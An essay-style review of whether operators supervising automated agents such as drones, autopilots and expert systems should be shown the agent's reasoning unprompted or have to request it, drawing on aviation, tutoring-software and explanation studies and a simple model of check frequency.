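# Push versus pull access to an automated agent's reasoning, and timely human intervention

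## What it means to be shown an agent's reasoning or to ask for it

Automated systems ("agents") such as autopilots, warehouse robots and AI software agents act on their own for a time, usually supervised by a person (the "operator") who can correct or stop them. Push access shows the operator what the agent is doing and why without a request, while pull access requires the operator to press a button, enter a command or open a log to find out. Designers of cockpits, control rooms and medical software have long had to choose between the two or combine them. The choice matters most when the agent starts to go wrong and the operator has to notice.

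Suppose an operator watches six survey drones from one console. Dirt on a sensor makes drone four detect an obstacle that isn't there, and the drone turns east to fly around it. After three minutes on this detour, it will no longer have enough charge to get home.

In one version of the story, a line of text appears beside the drone's icon as it turns: "Rerouting east, obstacle on forward sensor, none on map." The operator is busy with another drone but reads the line within half a minute, opens the camera feed, sees empty sky and orders the drone back to its route.

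In the other version, the icon turns east with no text, and a small "why?" button sits next to it. Pressing the button brings up the same line. But the drones turn many times a day for good reasons (masts, birds, other aircraft), so one more turn seems unremarkable. The operator presses the button after four minutes, when the battery figure has begun to look odd. The explanation is accurate, but it comes too late to stop the drone from coming down in a field.

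The example slightly favors the console with the text because it leaves out the rest of the day. That console also printed a line for every harmless turn of every drone, and an operator who has read forty of those may well skip the next. The operator with the button gave the survey the attention that reading those lines would have taken.

The three minutes are the intervention window, the time from when an agent starts to go wrong to the last moment when stepping in still helps. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission funded work on a closely related problem in nuclear safety, estimating the probability that an operator needs more time for a task than is available before undesired consequences occur. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report on people working with AI in military operations, describes operations so fast that nobody expects a person to step in before an error.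 The most a person can do is switch the automation off or change how it behaves from then on. Push and pull differ little as ways to prevent errors in such operations, and probably also when the window lasts for days.

The operator needs situation awareness inside the window. The National Academies use the definition of the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, which has three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending their meaning and projecting their status into the near future. With drone four, that means seeing the turn, understanding that the obstacle is false and foreseeing the flat battery, but the operator with the button saw only the turn.

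Taking in information also adds to an operator's workload, the share of their attention and effort that a task takes up. Hart and Staveland, who developed the NASA-TLX questionnaire, defined workload as the burden a person incurs to reach a particular level of performance. It therefore depends on the person as well as the task, and the same line of text may demand more of a novice than of a veteran. According to NASA, the questionnaire's overall score is a weighted average of six ratings (mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration).

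Transparency, finally, is how much of the agent's state, reasons, predictions and uncertainty the interface reveals. It is distinct from push. *Re-Framing Transparency, Interpretability, and Explainability for Multi-Agent Systems*, by Woodgate, Collins and colleagues, defines a thing as transparent to an observer to the degree that the observer can observe the relevant information about it. By that definition the two drone consoles are nearly equally transparent, since both operators could read the line. The paper also warns that available information is not always meaningful or usable, and much of the argument over push and pull is about that difference.

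### Three forms of push

A continuous display keeps the agent's state visible, audible or felt at all times. The text beside drone four is a continuous display if it stays on the screen and changes as the drone's reasons change. Such a display doesn't interrupt the operator, but it doesn't prompt the operator to look at it either.

An agent-initiated notice is a message that the agent sends when a set condition is met. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) describes a pop-up that appears when a system has low confidence in a prediction and prompts the user to weigh the explanation before making the final decision. Whether such a notice helps depends on the condition. If the dirty sensor registers its false obstacle with full confidence, a low-confidence pop-up never appears, but a rule that fires when sensor and map disagree would catch the fault at once.

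A checkpoint is a planned point at which the agent pauses until the operator has checked its work. Woodgate and colleagues mention explicit inspection points among the ways to make a system of several agents transparent to people. Drone four might hover at the edge of its planned corridor until someone approves the detour. The pause stops the drone's work but mostly keeps the intervention window open, although hovering also drains the battery. The operator has to respond, but can do so without reading the drone's reasoning.

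*A systematic review and taxonomy of explanations in decision support* (2020) classifies explanations differently, by what triggers them. Manual explanations appear on request, automatic ones always appear, and adaptive ones depend on the context. Manual explanations are pull, automatic ones are close to a continuous display, and most notices are adaptive. The taxonomy has no category for checkpoints, probably because the review deals with systems that give advice. These systems do nothing until the user acts, so every piece of advice already comes with a pause. Many designs also combine the routes, for example by showing a short line on the screen and the rest when the user clicks.

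### Three questions that studies often mix

Push and pull access differ in who starts the exchange. Either kind can provide information before or after a failure, and in any amount of detail. For example, an operator can ask about a drone's route before take-off, and a drone can send a ten-page account of its reasoning, unprompted, after a forced landing.

The vocabulary makes it easy to confuse who initiates an explanation, when it comes and what it contains. Some studies call an explanation "proactive" only if it comes before a failure. Here, unless otherwise stated, the word means an explanation that nobody requested. The National Academies divide transparency into "display transparency", which gives a real-time understanding of what the system is doing, and "explainability", which looks back at the logic behind an action or recommendation. This division is useful to designers, but it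 changes timing and content together. An experiment comparing a live status display with a detailed explanation available on request afterwards would vary all three, so if the display did better, nobody could tell which difference was responsible.

Arguments about attention can also confuse when people receive information with who initiates the exchange. The National Academies report a dispute between researchers who want more real-time transparency, because operators' understanding of a system goes out of date as it learns, and others, such as Miller, who think people in demanding military settings are too overloaded to review an AI system's performance as it runs. Miller's side would provide the information in training and briefings beforehand or in debriefings afterwards. This changes only the timing, since a briefing is as much push as a live screen. The National Academies treat whether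 to supply information continuously, in sequence or on demand as a separate question that still needs research.

### Typed questions: MYCIN

Pull access comes from expert systems, programs of the 1970s that gave specialist advice by applying hand-written if-then rules. One of them, MYCIN, was built at Stanford to help doctors treat infections. The doctor typed answers to its questions, and it then printed advice on likely organisms and drugs.

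Its explanations began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the project's own history, Edward Shortliffe had by 1973 added a RULE command that displayed the rule the program was considering as LISP code. The group saw that the same rule in English would partly justify the program's question to a doctor. Over the next two years, Randall Davis turned RULE into WHY and added a HOW command.

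Both commands relied on MYCIN working backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, the program looked for rules that could establish its identity. If one of those rules needed the organism's category, the program looked for rules about the category, and so on until it reached a fact that only the doctor could supply. It recorded each goal and rule in a tree, which WHY moved up and HOW moved down.

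*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, includes a session in which a doctor asks MYCIN for its reasoning. MYCIN's fifteenth question is whether the patient acquired the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. The reply restates the question, names the goal it serves (finding the organism's category) and lists what the program has already established, which is that the organism is Gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen. It then gives the rule being applied, which is that if the infection did not start in hospital, there is strong evidence, with a weight of 0.8, that the organism belongs to the enterobacteriaceae. A second WHY brings up the reason for finding the category, which is that it helps to identify the organism. Typing HOW and the number of a line in the reply brings up the grounds for that line. The grounds for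 the oxygen finding are another rule. For the Gram stain, MYCIN answers "You said so" and gives the number of the question the doctor answered.

This is very good pull access. The doctor can examine the one link in the chain that seemed doubtful, in as much depth as they like, and a colleague who has no doubts reads nothing extra. But the doctor could type WHY only when MYCIN had displayed a question and was waiting for an answer. Scott and colleagues note that a program that runs without questions gives its user no chance to ask until it has printed its conclusions, unless the user can interrupt it. MYCIN also only gave advice. It did nothing to the patient while the doctor read, so asking used up none of the intervention window, as it would with a drone that keeps flying while its operator reads.

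Gilbert (1989) reviewed explanations of this type in *Explanation and dialogue* and found other limits: they were wordy, shaped more by the structure of the rules than by the reader's needs, and prone to give minute detail to someone who wanted an overview. He also proposed that, outside special settings such as exams and court proceedings, people seem to want an explanation only after an "expectation failure", when something surprises them. Gregor and Benbasat reviewed empirical studies in *Explanations from intelligent systems* and reached a compatible view, that explanations matter when users perceive an anomaly, want to learn, or need a specific piece of knowledge to take part in solving the problem.

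The serious argument for pull is that if people need reasons only now and then, and know when they need them, showing reasons all the time wastes attention. *A Survey of Explainable AI* describes the resulting design as "wait and see", where users have a button within easy reach and decide whether to ask. The argument's weakness is its assumption that when something goes wrong, it will look wrong. Drone four's turn looked normal, so the operator felt no surprise and had no question.

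Researchers on explanation saw some of this themselves. Gilbert discussed "spontaneous" explanations, which a system would attach to its output whenever it could work out that the user would be puzzled, though he thought the necessary models of users were a very long way off. Gregor and Benbasat found that people appear not to use explanations that take too much effort to get, and they recommended automatic ones where these can be fairly unobtrusive. (The MYCIN group's survey of 200 physicians did put good explanations at the top of the requirements for a consultation program, but wanting a facility and using it are different things.)

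### The silent autopilot

Push access comes from the study of cockpits and control rooms, where the machinery keeps running while people decide what to do. *The "Problem" of Automation* (Norman, 1989; published 1990) argued that accidents commonly blamed on too much automation come from poor feedback to the people in charge.

His main case is a China Airlines 747 that slowly lost power in its outer right engine in 1985. The loss would have swung the aircraft to the right, but the autopilot compensated until it reached its limit. By then, the crew did not have enough time to find the cause and act. The plane rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they recovered it. The autopilot had used up nearly the whole intervention window before anyone knew they needed to intervene.

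On another flight a fuel leak was making one wing lighter, and again the autopilot compensated. This time the second officer noticed that the level in tank three was dropping even though he was feeding all three engines from tank two. He told the captain, who sent him to look at the wing from the cabin. Meanwhile, the captain noticed that the control wheel was turned to the right. By then the aircraft was about 2,000 pounds out of balance.

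Norman then asks the reader to imagine that the captain had handed the controls to a first officer instead of the autopilot. The first officer would have made the same corrections, but would probably have said something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more", whereas the autopilot gave no such warning. Norman also describes a 1979 crash on Cape Cod that involved no automation. The first officer failed to realise that the captain, who rarely answered callouts anyway, had become incapacitated. When United Airlines had captains feign subtle incapacitation in a simulator, a quarter of the aircraft hit the ground.

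The cases support notices initiated by the agent better than they support continuous display. An autopilot turns the same control wheel that the pilots use, so the information was in plain view throughout both flights, yet the crews missed it. In an informal replay of the fuel leak in a NASA simulator, the second officer missed the wheel position again, despite having read the accident report. What worked in the real flight was a person speaking up, and the nearest automated equivalent is a notice initiated by the agent. But Norman was wary of the notices of the time, which were alarms that each fired at a single threshold. He wanted continual feedback that informs without intruding, like talk among a good crew. He admitted that nobody knew how to build this, and that existing attempts tended to irritate as much as they informed. Researchers developing ecological interface design around the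 same time looked for an answer in better displays.

This evidence is only suggestive. Accident reports cover the flights on which a comment would have helped but omit the thousands on which it would have been unnecessary, and a thought experiment cannot fill that gap. Even so, Norman later applied the same diagnosis to automated cars, arguing that automation is most dangerous when it is nearly complete because its supervisors become complacent. Complacent supervisors are also unlikely to ask for an agent's reasoning by pressing a "why?" button.

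### What a fair comparison would have to measure

A fair test would give two groups of operators the same words about the same faults and vary only whether the agent or the operator starts the exchange. The faults would be rare among many harmless events, because otherwise push would seem to have no drawbacks. The operators would also have other work to do, which keeps the test from making pull look quicker than it is.

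The main outcome is whether the operator intervenes before the intervention window closes. Timing must start when the agent goes wrong. If it starts when the operator opens the explanation, it leaves out the time before the operator suspected anything, which makes pull access look much better than it is.

Interventions also have to be correct. An operator who cancels every detour will catch all those caused by a dirty sensor, but will eventually cancel one that was needed to avoid a mast, and the drone will crash. One experiment the National Academies cite therefore measures separately how often people use an agent's advice when it is correct and how often they reject it when it is wrong. Trust is a poor substitute for either measure because, according to the same report, explanations can raise trust, at the risk of over-reliance, even when they contain no meaningful new information.

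The demand on operators' attention also needs to be measured during the hours when no drone goes wrong, because the text keeps appearing then too. Operators can rate that demand on the NASA-TLX. The state of the survey work on the other five drones provides a second measure, which may not match the operators' ratings.

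## How asking uses up the time left to intervene

An operator who relies on pull access must notice that something is odd, decide that it is worth asking about, choose a question, wait for the answer, read it, decide what to do and act, all before it is too late to intervene. The agent keeps going wrong throughout. With push access, the operator only has to notice the message, read it, decide what to do and act.

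### From noticing to acting

Noticing a reason to ask is the weakest step in asking, because it requires the information that the request would bring. If the operator of drone four had known that the map showed no obstacle, they would have pressed "why?" at once, but they had to press it to learn that. A NASA report on how pilots monitor their aircraft describes a cycle that begins when a pilot identifies a gap or a puzzle in their understanding of the situation. What the pilot already believes then guides where they look and what they expect to find. If an agent's mistake fits what its operator already believes, nothing starts the cycle. In the report, the cycle can also start with an alert or a remark from a colleague, which it calls "pushed" information.

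Pull access therefore suits faults with early, obvious symptoms. An operator who sees a drone flying in circles will ask why, but in drone four's case the operator noticed the low battery figure too late.

An operator who notices something still has to judge whether the answer is worth the interruption. Most turns are harmless, so the guess "probably a mast" is nearly always right. People may also underrate explanations in general. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) reports an experiment in which participants undervalued explanations even when these complemented what they already knew and made their decisions more accurate. Chan links this to a failure of contingent reasoning, the process of thinking through in advance what one would do with each possible answer.

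The person asking may also ask about the wrong thing. Asking drone four how long its detour will take brings a correct answer but leaves the false obstacle undiscovered. The NASA report describes a fatal case, Turkish Airlines flight 1951, in which the pilots looked into an anomaly that wasn't the most dangerous one. A failed radio altimeter made the aircraft behave unexpectedly on its approach. The pilots were busy with their landing checklist and with two contradictory speedbrake indications, one meaning "armed" and the other "do not arm". While they tried to sort these out, their airspeed fell below its target and they lost control.

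An answer may arrive in a moment, or take much longer if the agent has to compose its explanation or send it over a slow link. Reading the answer also takes time. *Less or More* (2025), a study of AI recommendations on very small devices, found that people took significantly longer to choose a recommendation when it came with an explanation. When explanations were always on screen, structured ones added less than half as much time as unstructured ones.

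People can also save time by skimming. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), many participants missed an attention test hidden in the explanations, though the researchers later thought they had hidden it too well. The AI had agreed with the participant's first choice in all of those trials, and the paper suggests that people may read closely only when they hope to learn something new. If so, this favors pull, because someone who asks a question presumably wants to know the answer.

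Even an operator who understands the explanation still has to decide what to do. If it is "obstacle on forward sensor, none on map", the sensible next step is to open the camera feed, which takes more seconds. Sending the order and turning the drone for home take more time too.

### A model of regular checks

A small model shows where the time goes. Let the intervention window last W seconds and let the operator check the agent every D seconds. Let h be the handling time, from the start of the check that reveals the fault until the correction takes effect. The operator has to begin that check within W − h seconds of the start of the fault. If the fault starts at a random moment, the wait for the next check is equally likely to be anything from zero to D seconds. When W is longer than h, the probability of catching the fault in time is therefore

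P = min(1, (W − h)/D)

and when W is shorter than h, it is zero.

The model assumes that checks come at even intervals and that other work never delays them. It also assumes that W and h don't vary, that faults come one at a time, and that any check made during a fault reveals it. These assumptions make the operator's performance look better than it would be in practice. Assuming that the operator never notices a fault between checks has the opposite effect, because real faults sometimes attract attention.

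If an operator has a 60-second window to intervene, needs 20 seconds of handling time and checks the agent every 120 seconds, a check must fall within the first 40 seconds of the window, so the chance of success is 40/120, or one in three. Explanations fast enough to halve the handling time to 10 seconds would raise the chance only to 50/120, about 42%, because the average wait for the next check would still be 60 seconds, as long as the whole window. If the agent can detect its own fault and send a notice that the operator sees within 10 seconds, at least 50 seconds would remain for the 20 seconds of handling.

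Checking each agent every 40 seconds catches every fault. But if a check takes 5 seconds, each agent takes up 12.5% of the operator's attention, so eight agents take up all of it and leave no time to handle a fault. When a check reveals a fault, the operator needs another 15 seconds to handle it, so the checks on the other seven agents all run 15 seconds late.

Real operators can struggle with fewer. *Real-time prediction of short-timescale fluctuations in cognitive workload* reports an experiment in which participants monitored and refueled a fleet of simulated drones. Their performance dropped sharply when the fleet grew from three drones to five, and again when it grew from five to seven. Participants had to track the drones by eye as unlabeled shapes, so these numbers don't apply directly to a console with named icons.

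The assumption that every check reveals the fault is the least realistic. Suppose instead that a check has only a 50% chance of doing so, independently of the checks before it. With a check every 40 seconds, exactly one falls within the usable time, and the operator catches half the faults. More frequent checks give more chances at a higher price:

| Time between checks | Attention per agent | Faults caught if every check reveals them | Faults caught if half the checks do |
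|---|---|---|---|
| 120 seconds | 4% | 33% | 17% |
| 40 seconds | 12.5% | 100% | 50% |
| 20 seconds | 25% | 100% | 75% |
| 10 seconds | 50% | 100% | 94% |

The last column is still too optimistic for a fault like drone four's. Repeating checks adds little when they all fail for the same reason, and a turn that looks harmless at one check will look just as harmless ten seconds later.

An operator can press "why?" at every check, so that asking doesn't depend on noticing something suspicious. This is probably the best way to use a pull system when the stakes are high. But if a check with an explanation takes 15 seconds, repeating it every 40 seconds uses 37.5% of the operator's attention, so one person can look after two agents but not three. If the explanation were already displayed beside the icon, the operator would still have to read it but wouldn't have to ask for it and wait.

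### How often a supervisor should look

The idea that people check things one after another is old in research on monitoring. In *The Human Operator as a Monitor and Controller*, Senders (1964) argued that people in real situations divide their attention among many sources, sampling them in sequence because their eyes can fixate on only one place at a time. Senders observed that most theory instead treated the operator as someone who controls a single thing continuously.

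In signal theory, if the fastest component of a signal repeats f times a second, slightly more than 2f evenly spaced readings a second are enough to reconstruct it, so a slowly drifting fuel level needs few readings. The rule doesn't help much with a sensor that fails without warning, where the time available to intervene has to determine how often to check.

Sampling also uses resources. Sheridan (1970), in *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample*, gave a procedure for finding the wait between samples that yields the most value, assuming that the supervisor resets the controls after each sample using the best information available. The procedure uses Bayesian preposterior analysis, which calculates a sample's value in advance by averaging over everything the sample might show.

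In the example with the 60-second window, a 5-second check every 40 seconds adds up to an hour of attention per agent over an eight-hour shift. If the agent goes wrong once a shift on average and every check reveals the fault, the checks are worthwhile when missing a fault would be worse than losing an hour of the operator's time. Checking half as often would take half the time and catch half as many faults, so in this simple case the operator should check every 40 seconds or not at all. If the agent failed only once a month, a missed fault would have to do far more harm to justify the same hour every day.

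People don't follow such optimal schedules closely. In an experiment in *Supervisory sampling and control*, participants decided when to sample a randomly varying quantity and how to set a control to match it. Every sample and every error carried a penalty. Although participants could work at their own pace, they departed from the optimal strategy in several consistent ways.

A steady schedule is even harder to keep over a long shift. According to the NASA report, performance can decline after as little as 15 minutes of sustained attention, even without interruptions, and pilots' minds wander when little is happening. The report concludes that telling pilots to stay vigilant won't work. Stronger motivation might improve monitoring over short periods, but the report favors training pilots in the underlying skills, including task management.

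### Looking as a form of asking

Airliners continuously display the state of their automation. Short labels called flight mode annunciations, on the same screen as speed and altitude, show which modes control the aircraft's speed, vertical path and lateral path. The pilot still has to choose to look at them, so they work much like a pull system in which the request is an eye movement.

Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens tested how well this works in an eye-tracking study published in 2007. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes the set-up. Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines, all of whom flew only the Boeing 747-400, each made a one-hour simulated flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles. The researchers planted several events to see whether the pilots would notice. Three times, they changed a mode label to one that did not belong in that phase of the flight.

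Sarter (2024), in *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft*, a review for the US Federal Aviation Administration, reports that the pilots looked at the labels only 2.5% of the time, in glances that averaged 0.4 seconds. That is about 225 glances an hour, or one every 16 seconds if they were evenly spread. Since a label of a few letters doesn't take long to read, the pilots neglected the labels less than the percentage suggests.

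More worryingly, although 10 to 12 of the 20 pilots looked at each false label, only one pilot, on one occasion, noticed that the label was wrong. In the pilots' defense, the false labels did not affect the flight. Speed and altitude stayed normal, and pilots who trusted those readings over the labels came to no harm.

Another planted event, a change of cruising altitude, did have consequences. It put the autopilot into a mode called VNAV ALT, in which the aircraft would not start its descent at the planned point unless the pilot took an extra step. Mumaw and Billman's *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* reports that four of the 20 pilots set the right mode in time. Of the other 16, nine looked at the display of the wrong mode but did nothing about it. Many of the pilots whose aircraft stayed level were surprised and could not explain why it had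 not descended.

So more pilots failed after looking than failed because they hadn't looked. If the four successful pilots also read the label, then 4 of the 13 who looked acted on it, a lower success rate than the 50% in the table above. The label may be part of the problem, because "VNAV ALT" only names a mode. Pilots had to remember what the mode does, and not all of them could. A line such as "will not descend at the planned point" might have worked better in the same place, but the study didn't test one.

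Other studies in Sarter's review differ on how often pilots look at the mode labels. Björklund and colleagues (2006) recorded 418 mode changes on twelve simulated flights from Amsterdam to London. The pilots looked at the new label within 10 seconds after 47% of the changes, between 10 and 20 seconds after another 13%, and never after the remaining 40%. This doesn't fit the model's regular checks, under which pilots would eventually look at every new label. By contrast, Dill and Young (2015) studied ten crews in a NASA simulator and found that the monitoring pilot looked at the labels every 4.1 seconds on average.

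Sarter found that the two pilots tend to look at much the same things on approach, so the second pilot may also miss what the first one misses.

### Reading explanations against the clock

An operator who asks late in the window has to read the answer in a hurry. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) examines how time pressure affects people's use of AI advice. Participants prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by working through sets of logical rules. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one the other 20%. It gave a short reason that participants could check against the rules.

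In the second of two experiments, some of the 316 participants saw a timer that recommended 60 seconds per alien, and the rest did not. Among those who got the advice and its reason along with the puzzle, the timer cut the average time from 76 seconds to 41. It also raised overreliance, the share of poor advice that participants followed, from 41% to 59%. When participants had to answer on their own before seeing the advice, overreliance rose less, from 36% to 44%, but under the timer they took 14 seconds longer than those who saw the advice at the start.

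Under the timer, participants who saw the advice at the start still scored higher than those who had no AI (0.74 out of 1, compared with 0.51). The timer's effect on overreliance is also uncertain. In the first experiment, where the same 159 people worked both with and without a timer, Swaroop and colleagues found no significant rise, perhaps because people who had worked under pressure continued to overrely on the AI afterwards.

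Time pressure can increase or decrease people's reliance on a machine. Swaroop and colleagues cite work by Cao and colleagues in which people answered first and then saw the AI's advice. Giving them less time to revise their answer usually made them rely on the advice less. Both effects make sense if people in a hurry tend to keep whatever answer they already have, whether it came from the AI or from themselves. When someone supervises an agent, the answer already in place is the agent's own action, so a hurried supervisor would probably be more likely to let it continue.

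In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) had 302 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine. Participants made an initial judgment, saw the AI's advice and then made a final judgment. In one condition, they earned a bonus only for correct answers given within 30 seconds. Among those who received explanations written by ChatGPT, this limit made people significantly worse at accepting good advice and at rejecting bad advice, though overall accuracy fell only slightly. These explanations were a hard test because ChatGPT wrote them to justify the AI's verdict whether it was right or wrong.

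The participants also used less time than the limit allowed. Without the limit they spent about 30 seconds on each review, so they could have kept working at their usual speed. With it they spent about 20 seconds, and Haduong and Smith attribute the worse decisions to this rushing. An operator who knows that the time to intervene is running out may likewise rush and leave some of it unused.

In both studies the explanations appeared without a request, so the participants' times don't include how long it takes to notice a problem, decide to ask and choose a question. Swaroop and colleagues leave open how people under time pressure would use advice that they had to click to see. *Beyond the Black Box*, a paper on explanations in AI-assisted decisions, concludes that fuller explanations can add most to mental burden and processing time when people are short of time, face a complex task and doubt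 the machine. Operators who press "why?" late in the window are likely to be in that position, and a one-line answer, with more detail available on request, would serve them better than a full account.

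## How often people ask for explanations that are offered

An explanation behind a button helps only the operators who press it. Studies that have counted requests report rates from 7% to 80%, partly because they counted different things. A request might be a wish for an explanation noted in a diary, a single click in a two-hour session, or a click for each piece of advice. Most of the studies also used software that advises or teaches, so the situation did not worsen while the user decided whether to ask.

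### Questions put to expert systems

By the 1990s, designers had been adding commands like MYCIN's WHY and HOW to expert systems for years. In *The Use and Effects of Knowledge-based System Explanations*, Dhaliwal and Benbasat (1996) noted that designers took the need for explanations for granted, without a theory of why anyone would use them. According to the paper, how much people ask probably depends on their expertise, the types of explanation offered and how far they agree with the system.

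*An experimental investigation of the use of explanations provided by knowledge-based systems* (Dhaliwal, 1993) tested all three with 80 novices and experts who used an expert system for financial analysis. Expertise affected which types of explanation people chose, but not the proportion they opened. People opened explanations of the system's conclusions significantly more often than general explanations available beforehand.

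Dhaliwal's participants asked for explanations least when they agreed with the system either very much or very little, and most in between. The drop at low agreement complicates the idea that disagreement prompts questions. Perhaps people who are sure that a system is wrong see no point in hearing its reasons. Their not asking is probably harmless in supervision, because an operator who is certain that drone four has made a mistake can call it back without knowing why it turned, while an operator who fully agrees with the drone neither asks nor acts.

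In *The use of explanations in knowledge-based systems* (Mao and Benbasat, 2000), participants thought aloud while they used a financial analysis system. Participants asked for explanations when the output seemed anomalous and they struggled to make sense of it. This matches Gregor and Benbasat's review.

A 1995 experiment shows that the effort of asking affects how often people request explanations. In *An experimental study of the use and effects of hypertext-based explanations*, Mao gave 26 professionals and 29 accounting students one of two systems that contained the same information. One provided explanations through hypertext links and the other as linear text. Both experts and novices requested significantly more deep explanations, which supply the background knowledge behind the advice, when they had the links.

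People also use explanations more when they have to solve a problem together with the system. Gregor's *Explanation from knowledge-based systems and cooperative problem solving* reports this result from a field experiment with 41 users of a personal financial planning system. The effect was stronger among users who had explored the explanations more fully during a guided practice stage. Someone who supervises an agent that works alone has less reason to ask for explanations than these users did, but practice with the "why?" button might lead them to ask more often.

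### Everyday software

The lowest rate comes from ordinary consumer software. Bunt, Lount and Lauzon (2012), in *Are Explanations Always Important?*, interviewed 21 people about intelligent features they already used and had another 14 keep a diary for two weeks. The diarists wanted an explanation in only 7% of their entries. The interviews suggested that this was because people often understood the software well enough without an explanation, and because they expected reading one to take more effort than it was worth.

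These people might have clicked a button for an explanation even less often than they recorded wanting one in their diaries, since wishing takes no effort. *Identifying Explanation Needs* (2025) warns that people who are asked whether they want a particular explanation tend to accept, because accepting seems to take no effort. Open questions have a different bias, because people must imagine which explanations they might have wanted. Bunt and colleagues deliberately studied systems whose mistakes matter little. The 7% is good evidence about people who receive an odd suggestion from such software, but we can infer little from it about people who are responsible for six drones.

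### A button and an automatic page

The most direct comparison of push and pull comes from tutoring software. The program teaches an algorithm for constraint satisfaction problems, which involve choosing values for several variables without breaking the rules that connect them, as in making a timetable. It tracks how students use its tools and offers a hint, such as to use the reset button less, when a student's habits resemble those of earlier students who learned little. A button under the hint, labeled "Why am I delivered this hint?", opens the first of six pages about how the program chose it.

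*Toward Personalized XAI* (Conati, Barral and colleagues, 2019) tested this button with 30 students who each received at least one hint. The researchers showed them the button beforehand and told them that using it was optional. Twenty-four students opened an explanation at least once, and on average those 24 did so for three quarters of their hints. Across all 30 students, the average was 60%. That is a high rate, but students received only 2.6 hints on average, so the novelty had little time to wear off. Of the six who never asked, three found the hints self-explanatory and three had no use for the hints.

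In the team's earlier pilot study, nine students pressed an "explain hint" button for 51% of their hints. But the button only opened a form where they could describe the explanation they wanted, and in 6 of their 44 responses they said they wanted none. If those don't count as requests, the rate is about 44%. The students also knew that the researchers were looking for ideas about explanations, which probably encouraged them to press the button.

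In the main study, students with a high need for cognition, an inclination towards effortful thinking, spent more time looking at the explanations. Conati and colleagues describe a related pattern in two studies of a music recommender. When people had to open the explanations, their need for cognition influenced how the explanations affected their confidence in the playlists they made. In a follow-up that always displayed the explanations, the researchers found no effect of need for cognition. Explanations that people must open may therefore fail to reach some people who would see them if they were always displayed.

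*Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics* (Bahel, Sriram and Conati, 2024) tested this with students who scored low on both need for cognition and conscientiousness. The earlier study suggested that such students would tend to ignore explanations but could learn from them. Sixteen students had the original button. For another 23, the first page of the explanation opened automatically next to each hint, and they could click through to the rest. Three of the 23 never received a hint, leaving 20. An eye tracker recorded how long students looked at the explanations.

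| | Button (16 students) | Automatic first page (20 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Students who had the first page open at least once | 7 | 20 |
| Students who went on to further pages | 3 | 14 |
| Average attention to explanations per hint | 6.6 seconds | 34.1 seconds |
| Average share of the possible improvement in test score | 20% | 70% |

The averages leave out a few students with outlying results, and those for attention also leave out three whose eye-tracking data were lost.

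The second row is the fairest comparison, because students in both groups had to open the further pages themselves. Showing the first page automatically led many more students to ask for the next. Students who received the first page automatically looked at it for about as long as those who chose to open it (12 and 13 seconds per hint). Their interest faded with repetition, from roughly 5 to 40 seconds on each of the page's first three appearances to 5 seconds or less on the fourth to sixth.

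Nine of the 16 students with the explanation button never pressed it. Four saw no need for an explanation, and two wanted to concentrate on the problem without distraction. The other three had not noticed the button, so they had not decided against asking.

The automatic version differed in another way that complicates the comparison. If students tried to close the explanations within 27 seconds, a box described the value of reading them and asked whether they still wanted to close them. Ten of the 20 students saw this box, and seven dismissed it. The other three stayed for another 10, 20 and 28 seconds and opened more pages. Without those three, 11 of the 20 would still have gone beyond the first page. The three students' 58 extra seconds can account for at most 4 of the 34 seconds in the group's average. The box may still have influenced what students did at later hints, including those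 who dismissed it.

The difference in learning is surprisingly large. In the earlier study, students who opened explanations achieved 49% of the possible improvement and students who had none achieved 45%, a difference that was not significant. Bahel's button group achieved only 20%. The two studies recruited different kinds of students, but having to open one more page seems unlikely to explain so large a gap. Bahel and colleagues also found a moderate correlation (0.5) between attention and learning across both groups combined. This adds little evidence that reading the explanations helped, because the group with the automatic page was higher on both measures, and pooling the groups would produce a correlation even if reading made no difference within either. The two students in the button group who spent by far the most time on the explanations learned very little.

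The automatic page may also have had drawbacks. Students who received it tended to rate the explanations as more distracting and confusing, though not significantly, and two complained that the hints and explanations appeared too often. The experiment is good evidence that push gets reluctant people to read explanations, but it couldn't show whether they would catch a fault in time, because it gave them none to find.

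### Paying to ask about a robot's plan

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which 27 people played the commander of a search-and-rescue robot in a damaged building. The robot knew which corridors rubble had blocked or opened, while the commander had an older map. For each of 12 maps, the robot proposed a route, and the player judged whether it was the best route or only a workable one. Players earned 50 points for a correct judgment and lost 20 for a wrong one. They also lost 5 points each time they requested an explanation, but they could skip a map without penalty.

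Players asked considerably less often about routes that were the best on their own map than about routes that looked needlessly long, but they still asked about the best routes around a third of the time. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute these requests to the game's penalties, which encouraged caution. The rules set a 400-point penalty for approving an impossible route, although the game contained none. Players also seemed to fall into two groups, one much more inclined to ask than the other, so the average rate may describe few of them well.

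Players asked the fewest questions about the routes with the highest cost on the robot's map, 16 compared with 5.5 for the routes the robot would otherwise have chosen. The robot proposed these routes deliberately, to match what the player expected. But a robot with an outdated map could propose the same routes by mistake, and players would presumably question them just as rarely.

### Mistakes that look right

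People who ask only when surprised won't question a mistake that looks normal, as drone four's turn did. *Finding Uncommon Ground* (2025) argues that people who generally trust an AI system will mostly ask for an explanation when it does something unexpected. But the argument is about settings like household robotics, where people can easily recognize errors, such as a robot putting a saucepan in the fridge.

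Interviews about social media also suggest that surprise prompts people to ask for explanations. In *To Explain Or Not To Explain* (2025), users wanted an explanation as soon as they came across an irrelevant recommendation, and otherwise mostly when the content was unfamiliar. But they wanted to know how the platform handled their personal data even when the recommendation was familiar, so a standing concern about a particular risk can also prompt questions. For example, an operator who had recently lost a drone to a dirty sensor might ask about every unexplained detour for weeks.

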